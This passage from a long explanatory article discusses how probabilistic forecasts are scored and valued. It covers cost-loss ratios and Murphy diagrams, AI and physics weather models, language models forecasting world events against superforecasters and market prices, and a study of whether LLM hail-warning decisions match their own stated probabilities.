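| Frost, high critical temperatures | 15 | up to 11% higher | up to 15% larger |
| Heat, high critical temperatures | 10 | up to 9% lower | up to 18% smaller |
| Wind power | 1 to 15 | slightly lower | small differences in both directions |

The two models were almost level for temperature at 15 days on the usual overall score, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The CRPS adds up the Brier score for the event "the temperature will be below *z*" over every possible temperature *z*.

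A frost decision uses very little of that scale. The expected damage *D* is the average, over the three degrees above the critical temperature, of the forecast probability that the temperature will be below each value. A farmer with a critical temperature of −4 °C uses only the part of the forecast between −4 °C and −1 °C, while one with a critical temperature of 4 °C uses only the part between 4 °C and 7 °C. These parts do not overlap, so one model can be better in the first and worse in the second, but the CRPS adds the two together. In the wind task, choosing a bid uses nearly the whole range of wind speeds, which is probably why its results stayed closer to those of the overall score.

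The reason the AI model did better in the cold is less clear. Raeth and Ludwig doubt that a general bias explains it, because the forecasts showed none at 10 to 15 days and the differences persisted when both kinds of mistake counted equally. But their check averages over all forecasts, so a model that was too warm on the coldest nights and too cool on mild ones could pass it.

The percentages are the largest differences across many combinations of critical temperature and *r*. They also leave out some of the farmer's costs, because protection is free in this task when it saves the whole crop. A real farmer would have to pay for protection on those nights even with perfect forecasts. If that spending equalled the farmer's other costs, a 15% saving would be about 7.5% of the total.

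### The users behind a score

Every proper score is the loss from some decision, and every decision with bounded losses yields a proper score. The frost result therefore does not show that scores measure something separate from decisions.

A decision can be turned into a score by scoring the forecaster on the loss the user incurs by acting on the forecast. If the forecaster announces something other than what they believe, the user takes the action that would be best if the announcement were true. By the forecaster's own beliefs, that action can't have a lower expected loss than the one an honest forecast would have led to. The score is therefore proper, meaning that no announcement has a better expected score than an honest one. A dishonest announcement can sometimes do equally well, since a farmer who protects whenever *D* exceeds 0.4 does the same thing at 0.41 as at 0.99. Conversely,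 any proper score is the loss function of a person who has to decide which probability to announce and whose loss is the score.

For yes-or-no events the link is more specific. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, set out a family of very simple scores, one for each cost-loss ratio *c* between 0 and 1. If the stated probability is *p*, the score is

- *c* if *p* is above *c* and the event does not happen (the user protected for nothing),
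- 1 − *c* if *p* is at or below *c* and the event happens (the user should have protected),
- 0 otherwise.

This is what a user with ratio *c* loses compared with someone who knew the outcome, measured in units of the loss. Every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted sum of these threshold scores, apart from some technical conditions. The Brier score gives every ratio the same weight. If the event does not happen, for example, only users with ratios below *p* have wasted money, and twice the sum of their losses is

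2 ∫₀ᵖ *c* d*c* = *p*²,

which is the Brier penalty. The logarithmic score gives each ratio the weight 1 ÷ [*c*(1 − *c*)]. A user with a ratio of 0.01 then counts about 25 times as much as one with a ratio of 0.5. This is why the logarithmic score punishes false certainty so much more heavily, since that is what hurts users who act on very small chances.

Ranking forecasters by a single score therefore means choosing a population of users, even if unintentionally. The Brier score corresponds to the population Richardson described, in which cost-loss ratios are evenly spread. The CRPS corresponds to one in which critical temperatures are also spread evenly over the whole scale, unlike in any actual group of farmers.

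### When one forecaster is better for everyone

A reader who doesn't want to choose a population can look at all the threshold scores at once. Ehm and colleagues plot each forecaster's average threshold score, where lower is better, against the cost-loss ratio. They call the plot a Murphy diagram after Allan Murphy, who drew similar ones in 1977. If one forecaster's curve is never above another's, that forecaster is at least as good for every user in the cost-loss model and under every proper score. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the user's cost-loss ratio.

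In one of their examples, a panel of professional forecasters and a formula based on interest rates gave the probability that the US economy was shrinking in each of 186 quarters. The panel's curve was lower at every ratio, although the difference was statistically clear only at small ones. The panel had news from within the quarter that the formula did not use. It is uncommon for one forecaster to do better at every ratio. In another example, with artificial data imitating ten forecasters of world events, this happened in only 3 of the 45 possible pairs. One forecaster was best over a wide range of ratios, but four others were each best at some ratios. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) describes a similar case with real solar flare forecasts, where the choice between two systems depends on how a score weights the ratios. *Elicitability and Identifiability of Systemic Risk Measures*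 (2019) calls uniform superiority a "rare situation".

A theorem that the statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s explains why one source of information is rarely better than another for every user. The first is at least as good as the second for all users and decisions exactly when someone who had the first could imitate the second by adding random noise, without looking at the outcomes. For example, a telegraph company that ignores a random half of Finley's tornado forecasts is using a noisy copy of them, and nobody who understood both would prefer the copy.

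Most pairs of forecasters are not related in this way. The cautious rival imagined earlier forecast a tornado 20 times and was right 14 times, while Finley forecast one 100 times and was right 28 times. Randomly discarding some of Finley's tornado forecasts cannot reproduce the rival's record, because on average only 28% of the remaining forecasts would be right, compared with 70% of the rival's. Adding 80 random tornado forecasts to the rival's 20 cannot reproduce Finley's record either, because it would give about 15 hits instead of 28. Each forecaster had information the other lacked, so each is the better choice for some users. Finley saves more for users with a cost-loss ratio below 0.175, and the rival saves more for those with a ratio between 0.175 and 0.7.

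For reliable probabilities of a yes-or-no event, Blackwell's condition holds exactly when one Murphy curve is never above the other. But a user who takes unreliable forecasts at face value may lose money even though the forecasts contain good information. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) illustrates this with an ideal forecaster and several imitators who add noise to the ideal probabilities or distort them. The ideal forecaster is at least as good as the imitators at every ratio. For users with ratios around 0.2, the noisy imitator is better than those who systematically overstate or understate the probabilities.

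AI and physics-based weather models are hard to rank for every use, because neither kind's forecasts are simply the other's with noise added. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models with the European centre's high-resolution physics model on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022. All four gave single forecasts without probabilities. For every 100 heat records that occurred, the physics model caught about 53 and raised 99 false alarms, while Aurora, one of the AI models, caught about 27 and raised 11 false alarms. Training an AI model to minimise squared error can make it forecast fewer records, because the single forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes, which is rarely a record.

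The physics model generally did best when Biegert and colleagues scored forecasts only at places and times where a record had occurred, which leaves out false alarms. On a score that can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size, it did considerably worse than all three AI models at the longer lead times. These results fit the cost-loss model. Per 100 records, a user who acts on the physics model saves 53*L* − 152*C* compared with never protecting, and one who acts on Aurora saves 27*L* − 38*C*. The physics model is therefore better for users with a cost-loss ratio below about 0.23, and Aurora for those with a higher ratio.

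When Biegert and colleagues split one of the scores into its parts, resolution was similar across the models and most of the difference came from miscalibration, which a user with a long archive of past forecasts could correct. Anyone using the models' output uncorrected has to choose a model based on their cost-loss ratio.

### Value curves for AI forecasts

Several AI weather papers from 2026 report relative economic value, the share of a perfect forecast's savings that a user obtains, for a range of cost-loss ratios. These curves show what users gain from an ensemble. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* turned Aardvark Weather, an AI model that gives a single forecast, into an ensemble of 49 members. It compared the two on unusual weather, meaning values in the highest or lowest tenth for the local climate. The table shows the cost-loss ratios at which the single forecast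 and the ensemble had positive value one day ahead.

| Event | Single forecast | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual highs and lows on the global grid | 0.06 to 0.56 | 0.01 to 0.89 |
| Unusual warmth at weather stations | 0.06 to 0.56 | 0.01 to 0.71 |
| Unusual cold at weather stations | 0.05 to 0.71 | 0.01 to 0.89 |
| Unusual wind at weather stations | 0.08 to 0.28 | 0.04 to 0.25 |

A single forecast gives every user the same yes or no, as Finley's did, so it suits only users whose ratios fall between its two limits. With an ensemble, the orchard owner can act when two of 49 members predict frost, while someone with expensive protection waits for 30. The ensemble's extra range at the lower end may matter most, because the estimated ratios for raisin drying and orchards fall there and the single forecast has almost no value for those users. The ensemble's advantage also grows as forecasts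 look further ahead. Ten days ahead on the grid, the highest value for any user averaged 0.07 with the single forecast and 0.32 with the ensemble.

Even so, the ensemble is not better for every user. For unusual wind at stations, it has value up to a ratio of 0.25 and the single forecast up to 0.28, so the few users between those figures do better with the single forecast, although the ensemble's best value is higher (0.34 against 0.23). At about 30 Pacific stations, the ensemble was more valuable than the single forecast even though the average of its temperature forecasts was up to 13% less accurate two to four days ahead. The average leaves out the spread of the members, which the user's decision depends on.

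The forecasting company Salient compared its own AI model, GEM-2, with Google DeepMind's larger FGN and the European centre's physics-based ensemble. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (Rauba, Cikojević and colleagues, 2026) reports that all three ensembles struggled to provide value at ratios below 0.01 for rain, wind and the large-scale pressure pattern. Users with such ratios need to know whether a chance is nearer 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, which is hard to estimate from a limited number of simulations. GEM-2 did best for short-range temperature and for most forecasts of the day's high, while FGN was better one and two weeks ahead, especially for rain, wind and pressure.

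The differences are larger for heavy rain in the next few hours. *MW-Nowcast* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a Microsoft model that forecasts rain from radar images up to six hours ahead. In the United States, its forecasts for four and six hours ahead had positive value over a broad range of ratios, while the value of competing methods was close to zero. These curves are somewhat generous because they assume each user acts at the threshold that gives the best result, which a real user would have to find from past forecasts. Wang and colleagues also chose test cases with strong rain and severe storms. Heavy rain is rarer on ordinary days, so a larger share of warnings would probably be false, and users with high ratios would lose some of the value.

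### What the simulated users leave out

All these savings are hypothetical. Raeth and Ludwig say their cost functions represent plausible decision makers, not any actual farmer or grid operator. Real cost functions are often commercially or politically sensitive, and they list the need for well-defined ones as a limitation of their method. A plausible range of users is enough to show that rankings change with the critical temperature, but a farmer would need her own costs to work out which model to follow.

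She also needs a forecast of the night's lowest temperature, because that is what the crop responds to, but the frost task uses the temperature at midnight Universal Time. Rauba and colleagues point out that the lowest of a few snapshots can never be below the true minimum and is usually above it. A model could forecast the midnight temperature very accurately and still miss a frost at dawn.

Raeth and Ludwig followed earlier work in using a different record as ground truth for each model, ERA5 for the AI model and the European centre's own analysis of current conditions for the physics model. This avoids penalising a model for small differences between the two records. But it also makes costs harder to compare, because the two simulated farmers faced slightly different weather. If one record contained slightly fewer nights below −4 °C, the farmer whose costs came from that record would pay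 less even if the forecasts were no better. This effect could vary with the critical temperature, as the reported differences do, so incurred costs alone cannot show whether those differences come from the forecasts or the records.

Checking every model against the same record would remove this problem but introduce others. Biegert and colleagues warn that using ERA5 favours AI models, which were trained to reproduce it. They used the European centre's analyses for all four models and acknowledge that this slightly favours the physics model. They suggest repeating the test with weather station readings, which neither kind of model produces.

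Raeth and Ludwig also assume ideal decision makers, who trust the forecast completely and always take the action with the lowest expected cost. Real users can misread advice or disregard it. Olivetti, Messori and colleagues (2026), in *From Forecast Skill to Forecast Value*, extend relative economic value so that repeated false alarms reduce users' trust, and several misses in a row do more damage than the same misses would separately. They applied this extended measure to cities with high losses from weather hazards and found that a forecast's value depended on which of these effects they included and how strong they made them.

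For heat records, which model saves users more could depend on how far they trust its warnings. At a cost-loss ratio of 0.1, acting on every warning from the physics model saves about 38*L* per 100 records, against 23*L* for Aurora. But the physics model raises nearly nine times as many false alarms. If those led users to ignore a random 40% of its warnings, while Aurora's users still acted on all of theirs, the two models would save about the same. If users ignored any more of the physics model's warnings, Aurora would save more.

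## Language models that forecast world events

A language model, such as Claude or the models behind ChatGPT, is an AI system that has learned to produce text by training on large amounts of it. Weather models forecast a fixed list of quantities, but a language model will give a probability for almost any event someone can describe, such as an election result or a company's quarterly sales. Researchers can score these probabilities the same way they score forecasts of rain.

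It is harder to choose test questions for language models than for weather forecasts. A model trained on articles written after an election may repeat the result from them, and a model that can search the web may find the result there. Researchers call this leakage. Leaked answers get excellent scores but don't show how well the model would forecast next year's election.

### Asking before the outcome exists

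Researchers who use old questions try to avoid leakage by keeping only those settled after the model's training text ends, but this is easy to get wrong. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) used 3,000 settled yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. They treated questions settled from 30 June 2025 onwards as new to all four Claude models they tested. But they give January 2026 as the end of Claude Sonnet 4.6's training text, and 488 of the 1,152 supposedly new questions that model answered had settled by then. Any leakage seems to have helped it little, since it did no better on the 1,152 questions than its predecessor, whose training text ended about six months earlier.

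Live questions avoid the problem of leaked outcomes because forecasters answer them before the event happens. *WorldCup Arena* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) asked six models about each of the 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup before kickoff. The models could search the web freely because no page could yet report the score.

The forecasting website Metaculus does the same with a wider range of subjects in FutureEval, a tournament for AI forecasting programs, or bots. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the season that began in January 2026. Metaculus opened a new question every two hours and gave the bots 90 minutes to answer it. A typical question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver that quarter. Ten professional forecasters, chosen for their track records, answered 99 of the 297 scored questions. They had three days for each question and could discuss it among themselves,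 and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots.

Metaculus then ranked the 173 bots on the other 198 questions and combined the forecasts of the best ten into a team. Picking the ten that did best on the professionals' questions would have tilted the comparison in the bots' favour, because some would have qualified through luck on those same questions.

### Professionals and bots in late 2026

For each question, Metaculus divides the probability the bot team gave the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it, takes the natural logarithm and multiplies by 100. The result is the difference between two logarithmic scores and is positive when the bots do better. An average of −20 means that the bot team's probability for the actual outcome was typically about 18% lower than the professionals'.

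| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals' summer lead of 0.26 points per question has a two-sided p-value of 0.935. If the two teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. This does not prove they are equal, because the interval implied by the p-value, shown in the last row, is wide enough that either team could be six points better. The summer result is less precise than the spring one, and the change between them could easily be luck, but the improvement since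 mid-2025 is much too large to be explained that way.

Near-parity also holds only for the best bots. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08. In a joint ranking, individual professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, compared with nine of the top ten in spring.

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Half of the overall score comes from "dataset questions" about series such as share prices and conflict deaths, and half from "market questions" that the institute takes from forecasting sites. An earlier update, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for the superforecasters. It projected that language models would match superforecasters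 in late 2026.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the leading system came from a company called Cassi AI. A test of whether this system was as accurate as the superforecasters gave a one-sided p-value of 0.41, compared with 0.16 and 0.15 for two systems from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no model had done before.

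This is weaker evidence than FutureEval's, because the superforecasters last answered questions for ForecastBench in 2024 and the AI systems have since answered different ones. The institute adjusts the scores statistically for question difficulty, but acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. The reference point for the published scale has also shifted. *The copier line*, an independent analysis, found that the superforecasters' published index fell 4.7 points in four months as a result, although their adjusted score had not changed since July 2024.

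Results from open contests also need to be read with care, because they depend on who the opponents are. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, in the top 3%. But only 54 entrants answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot was also 33rd among those. More elaborate bots have done better. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, partway through the summer cup. De Neufville works with Preseen, which makes one of the competing systems, but he describes such placings as more like exhibition results than strict head-to-head tests.

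### Forecasting from the question alone

Li and colleagues' study found much less flattering results, because it gave each model only the text of a question. On questions settled from the end of June 2025 onward, the four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192. Stating the base rate every time would have scored 0.216, so the models' skill was between 0.11 and 0.15. Newer versions were no better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored slightly worse than Opus 4.1, by a statistically clear 0.009.

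An appendix splits the Brier score of a model labelled only "Opus" into the three parts described earlier.

| | Settled by the end of 2024 | Settled from 30 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Uncertainty | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 |

On the newer questions, Opus lost more skill to low resolution than to poor calibration. Perfect recalibration would remove the calibration error of 0.012 but raise skill only from 0.10 to 0.16. Opus's resolution was 0.034, while a perfect forecaster's would equal the uncertainty term, 0.215.

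Opus scored better on the newer questions, where it was less likely to have memorized the outcomes, but those questions were also easier. The uncertainty term of the Brier score fell by 0.018, more than the score itself did. Skill relative to the base rate fell from 0.11 to 0.10. Resolution fell by nearly 30%, as expected if the model had memorized some of the older outcomes, although a different mix of questions could have the same effect.

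Easier questions may also explain some of the differences between subjects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.126 on weather questions and 0.195 on sports. Li and colleagues take such gaps as evidence that subject matters more than the choice of model, but they don't give a base rate for each subject, and the weather questions may have had more lopsided outcomes.

### What search and scaffolding add

The tournament systems that come close to professionals have recent information and a good deal of software around the model, which developers call scaffolding. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, writes search queries, and discards old or irrelevant results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and sets a final probability. With this morning's news about a strike, a model can separate likely from unlikely settlements in ways it could not from the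 question alone. So a model can have low resolution without search and still nearly match professionals as part of a system that has it.

Tests that vary one factor at a time support this, though not uniformly. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) gave models news, market prices, both or neither for 100 events. Average Brier scores were best with both and worst with neither. In the spring FutureEval season, Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much the model reasoned, and the bot that reasoned more did better in every pair. Metaculus also ran DeepSeek-R1 with various search tools and with none. The model did better with Metaculus's usual news service than with no search, but the uncertainty intervals overlapped, so even 297 questions were too few to isolate the benefit.

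Scaffolding seems to matter more than it used to. Metaculus runs simple bots that all use the same short prompt. The best of them ranked second of 96 in spring 2025, 14th of 134 that autumn and 18th of 173 the following spring.

The models also differ, since most of the leading spring bots used GPT-5.4, which Li and colleagues did not test. The questions differ too, so comparing the 0.19 from Polymarket with the superforecasters' 0.081 on ForecastBench does not show that people are more than twice as good.

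### The market price as a baseline

A forecast that beats the base rate is useful to someone who knows only the base rate, but someone who can look up a market price already has something better than the base rate. If a contract that pays $1 if an event happens costs 60 cents, traders as a group consider the event roughly 60% likely, and an adviser who gives the same figure tells someone who has seen the price nothing new.

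Yang and colleagues' benchmark, Prophet Arena, measures both the accuracy and the usefulness of forecasts. It uses 1,367 events from Kalshi, a US prediction market, all settled before 11 October 2025. Of these, 76% were about sport. Every model received the same news summaries and current market prices before forecasting. The table gives three results for each of five models. Calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Unlike the reliability term, it does not square the gaps. Return is the amount paid back for each dollar bet on the forecasts.

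| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | Return per $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 | $0.943 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 | $0.864 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 | $0.909 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 | $0.883 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 | $0.805 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 | $0.899 |

The models rank differently across the three columns. Claude Sonnet 4 was the best calibrated but third on the Brier score, while Grok 4 was second on the Brier score and fourth on return. GPT-5 led on both Brier score and return, but betting on its forecasts would still have lost about six cents per dollar. The 95% interval for its return runs from about $0.90 to $0.985 per dollar bet, so the loss is unlikely to be bad luck.

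Brier score and return can rank forecasters differently because of the betting rule. Under this rule, a forecaster bets $1 on every contract, on Yes if the forecast is above the price and on No if it is below, however small the gap. Suppose Yes and No both cost 50 cents and the true probability of the event is 0.6. A forecaster who says 0.9 has a poor expected Brier score of 0.33, but she buys Yes and gets back $1.20 on average. One who says 0.49 has an expected score of 0.252, almost as good as the market's 0.25, but he buys No and gets back 80 cents on average. The first forecaster earns more because her forecast, though further from the true probability, is on the same side of the price.

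The rule also penalizes forecasters who mostly agree with the market. The prices of Yes and No can add up to slightly more than $1 because of fees, so a bet with no edge loses money on average. A sensible trader would not bet when her forecast was close to the price. The market's own figure of $0.899 is a poor benchmark because a forecast equal to the price produces a tie, and the rule as Yang and colleagues state it chooses Yes in a tie. The figure is therefore what someone would get back by buying Yes every time.

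*Foresight Arena* avoids betting altogether. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, subtract the forecaster's Brier score from the score of the market price on the same questions. Anyone who copies the price gets exactly 0. Because the uncertainty term is the same for both, it cancels, leaving

edge = (forecaster's resolution − market's resolution) + (market's reliability term − forecaster's reliability term).

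A forecaster can therefore beat the price either by separating the questions better or by correcting the price's miscalibration. On this measure, GPT-5's edge in Prophet Arena was 0.187 − 0.184 = 0.003. The model had seen the price, so it could have achieved nearly all of its good Brier score by repeating the price with small changes. It is hard to tell whether even the 0.003 is real. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that detecting an edge of 0.02 takes about 350 forecasts and that halving the edge quadruples the number. By the same scaling, detecting an edge of 0.003 would take more than 15,000 forecasts.

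The right baseline for a forecast depends on what the user would otherwise have known. A trader on Kalshi would otherwise rely on the market price, so market return measures a forecast's value to that trader reasonably well. A shipping firm that wants to know whether dockers will strike at a small port probably has no market price to consult, so a model that is modestly more accurate than the base rate could save it money, even if the same model would lose money on an exchange. Timing matters too, since in Prophet Arena several models were more accurate than the price when settlement was far off but less accurate as settlement approached.

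### Trading with real money

Results from later trading tests mostly match those from Prophet Arena. In *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the company Arcada Labs gave six language models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. The models could search the web and made decisions every 15 to 45 minutes without human approval. Each lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of its money. In the final month of the test, they could also trade real money on Polymarket, where they lost only 1.1% on average, but that average includes one model that never traded.

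Nechepurenko and Shuvalov object that trading profit mixes forecasting ability with timing, bet size and appetite for risk. The Polymarket results support this objection. Grok 4.20 won 71.4% of its settled positions and lost 1.85% of its money, while GLM-4.7 won 10.5% and lost 0.09%. A 90-cent contract usually wins but earns little, while a 5-cent contract rarely wins but pays twenty times its price. Frequent trading also costs money because the gap between the buying and selling price is often 2 to 5 cents. On Kalshi, the models made between 129 and 886 trades each.

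Four newer models traded with simulated money for three days in March. Their Polymarket results ranged from a gain of 6.02% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to a loss of 10.06% for Claude Opus 4.6. Zhang and colleagues say that three days are too few for any statistical conclusion. Simulated trades also always go through, whereas a real trade may fail for lack of a buyer or seller. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, includes much better results, reported by founders of AI forecasting companies from their own trading. The founders have something to sell, and the post's author, Scott Alexander, accepts that readers may be sceptical of such companies' claims.

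### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work to governments and businesses, also has a commercial interest in the answer. It mostly criticizes the benchmarks for what they leave out. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that ForecastBench has only yes-or-no questions, whereas most clients need probabilities for several outcomes or for a range of numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to add numerical questions in autumn 2026. FutureEval already has both kinds. Of the 99 spring questions that professionals answered, 27 asked for a number and nine offered several choices, and the bot team still came close to the professionals. But some bot makers found that they could gain points on numerical questions by putting all their probability on whole numbers, which people entering forecasts by hand could not easily do, and Metaculus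 had to change the format of those questions.

The company's complaint about copying is harder to answer. The Forecasting Research Institute had itself found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt, and that the model gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. After the July announcement of parity, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argued that nobody had explored whether the top systems were forecasting independently or just combining prices. *The copier line* partly answers that question. Of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, 442 scored worse than the price they had been shown, and none demonstrably beat it. The leading systems' scores are therefore no evidence that they add anything to the price, though this does not prove that they copy it.

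Copying a market price does no harm to a user who hasn't seen it, because the copied forecast is as accurate as the original. But a record built on copied prices gives that user no reason to trust the system on questions that no market covers. FutureEval keeps its professional forecasts hidden, so bots can't copy those, but a bot with web access can still look for a similar question on Polymarket. Scoring a system against the market price shows whether it adds information to the price. Measuring how well it forecasts on its own would require questions that no market covers.

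Good Judgment also doubts that "market questions" are as demanding as the name suggests. One example is whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, which a forecaster could largely answer from a sports database. The company also considers the human baseline too weak. The superforecasters of 2024 worked under time pressure and not in teams, with around eight answering each question, whereas the company normally assigns at least 16 and lets them update their forecasts. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. FutureEval's professionals provide a better test of this objection, because they answered the same questions as the bots and could talk to one another. They finished almost level with the bots.

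None of these tournaments gives credit for explaining a forecast or choosing the question. Good Judgment reports that in its trials, AI systems wrote questions that relied on nonexistent data or could not be clearly settled. De Neufville agrees that decision makers struggle to use the probability of a single outcome. They also need to know why the outcome is likely, what would make it more or less likely, and what would happen if they acted. He thinks AI could help because it can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. But a quick explanation can still be wrong, and checking whether AI helps would require scoring its reasons and its choice of questions, which a Brier score does not measure.

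## A hail-warning test: does the recommendation follow from the probability?

An adviser can give a good probability and then recommend an act that the probability doesn't support. Murphy's first kind of goodness, consistency, is the match between a forecast and what the forecaster believes. Outsiders can rarely check it because they can't see those beliefs. But when an adviser gives both a probability and a recommendation, each is evidence of what it believes, and an outsider can check whether the probability supports the recommendation.

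### Why forecasters shade their reports

Shading a forecast means announcing something other than what one believes. The best-known suspected case is "wet bias", or overstating the chance of rain. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared the US broadcaster's forecasts with the weather at 42 places over 14 months. The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day 4,930 times, and rain followed 5.5% of the time. The statistician Nate Silver, in a passage that Econlib reproduces, thinks most commercial forecasters overstate the chance of rain, probably on purpose. His explanation, quoted in The Waiter's Pad's *Is “wet bias” a bad thing?*, is that people notice unforecast rain more than they notice false alarms.

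A proper score discourages shading. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes 0.055 and announces 0.2 adds 0.021 to her expected penalty. Blame from viewers can work differently. Suppose it grows with the squared error, as the Brier penalty does, but is *k* times as heavy when it rains. If she believes *p* and announces *q*, her expected blame is

*kp*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²,

which is lowest at *q* = *kp* ÷ (*kp* + 1 − *p*). Unless she is certain, honesty is her best policy only when *k* is 1. When *k* is 4.3, a forecaster who believes 5.5% does best to announce 20%.

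Blame of this kind would also distort higher probabilities, so a forecaster who announced 50% would believe the chance was about 19%. But Bickel and Kim found that the Weather Channel's same-day forecasts from 40% to 90% were well calibrated. They suspect the software instead. Forecasters edited a description such as "partly cloudy", not the probability itself, and a program then made the smallest change to the underlying numbers that would fit the new description. Any chance up to 29% counted as dry, and the program seems to have treated all such chances as nearly equivalent. So poor calibration doesn't prove that anyone announced a figure they didn't believe.

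The bias was also smaller in later data. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) covered two years of forecasts for 734 stations. The Weather Channel's next-day chances of rain averaged 3.2 percentage points too high in the cool half of the year and 0.6 points too high in the warm half. The government's National Weather Service averaged 1.7 and 3.0 points too low. Part of that shortfall may exist because its website generally left out chances of 10%, so Bickel and colleagues had to count blanks as zero.

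### Asking language models about hail

An evaluator can ask a language model for the probability and the decision separately, as often as she likes. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with hail warnings for the Denver area. Their evidence came from HailFinder, a 1996 forecasting system whose builders included Allan Murphy. HailFinder is a Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by conditional probabilities, so Sun and colleagues could calculate the exact probability of significant or severe hail from seven atmospheric conditions. The "true" probability is therefore HailFinder's, and the study did not test it against real storms.

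Each language model read a short description of the seven conditions and stated the probability of hail. It then decided whether to issue a warning, either in the same conversation or in a new one where it could not see the probability it had stated. The prompt gave the losses from an unneeded warning and from missed hail, which always added up to 10. A correct decision carried no loss.

If an unneeded warning does 2 units of harm and missed hail does 8, the threshold rule that Finley's users needed is to warn when the probability of hail is above 2 ÷ (2 + 8), or 0.2. If a model gives a probability of 0.35 but doesn't recommend a warning, its recommendation is inconsistent with its forecast, whether or not it hails.

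Sun and colleagues defined regret as the expected loss from a decision minus the expected loss from the best decision. They split it into the extra expected loss a user would suffer by acting on the stated probability, and a remainder that arises when the model recommends a different action. The remainder can be negative. Suppose the true probability of hail is 0.4, and the model states 0.1 but recommends a warning anyway. Acting on the stated 0.1 would mean no warning and an expected loss of 3.2, compared with 1.2 for a warning. The wrong probability therefore adds 2 to the regret, and the contradictory recommendation subtracts 2. The total is zero, so an evaluator who scored only the warning would find no error.

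The hail test covered two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Sun and colleagues report how training changed the rate at which decisions agreed with stated probabilities, but not the rate before training or whether the models warned too often or too rarely. They give agreement rates for GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, on a simpler task. It had to estimate from a table of past cases how likely a new case was to be positive, and to label it under stated losses. The results table shows how often the label agreed with the probability.

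| When GPT-5.5 chose the label | Without reasoning | With medium reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| In a separate conversation | 87.0% | 98.4% |
| After stating the probability | 89.9% | 99.8% |
| Given only the probability, not the evidence | 87.7% | 100% |

With reasoning, the model's few contradictions almost disappeared once it was given a probability. The contradictions had probably arisen because it worked out a slightly different probability the second time. Without reasoning, it still contradicted the probability about one time in eight when that was the only information it had, which suggests it had trouble applying the rule.

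### What training repaired

Sun and colleagues then tried to improve the small models with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce answers that earn a high reward. One version rewarded accurate probabilities, another rewarded good warnings, and a third rewarded both. A fourth rewarded an accurate probability followed by a warning that fitted it. The table shows the changes in Qwen3-8B on the hail task. Regret is expressed as a fraction of the larger of the two losses, and lower is better. Agreement is in percentage points.

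| Training rewarded | Regret, separate | Regret, same conversation | Agreement, separate | Agreement, same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability only | −0.024 | −0.111 | −16.4 | −3.9 |
| Warning only | −0.184 | −0.032 | −11.9 | −0.3 |
| Both, on different examples | −0.159 | −0.123 | −0.2 | −12.0 |
| Probability, then a fitting warning | −0.008 | −0.122 | −32.9 | −8.9 |

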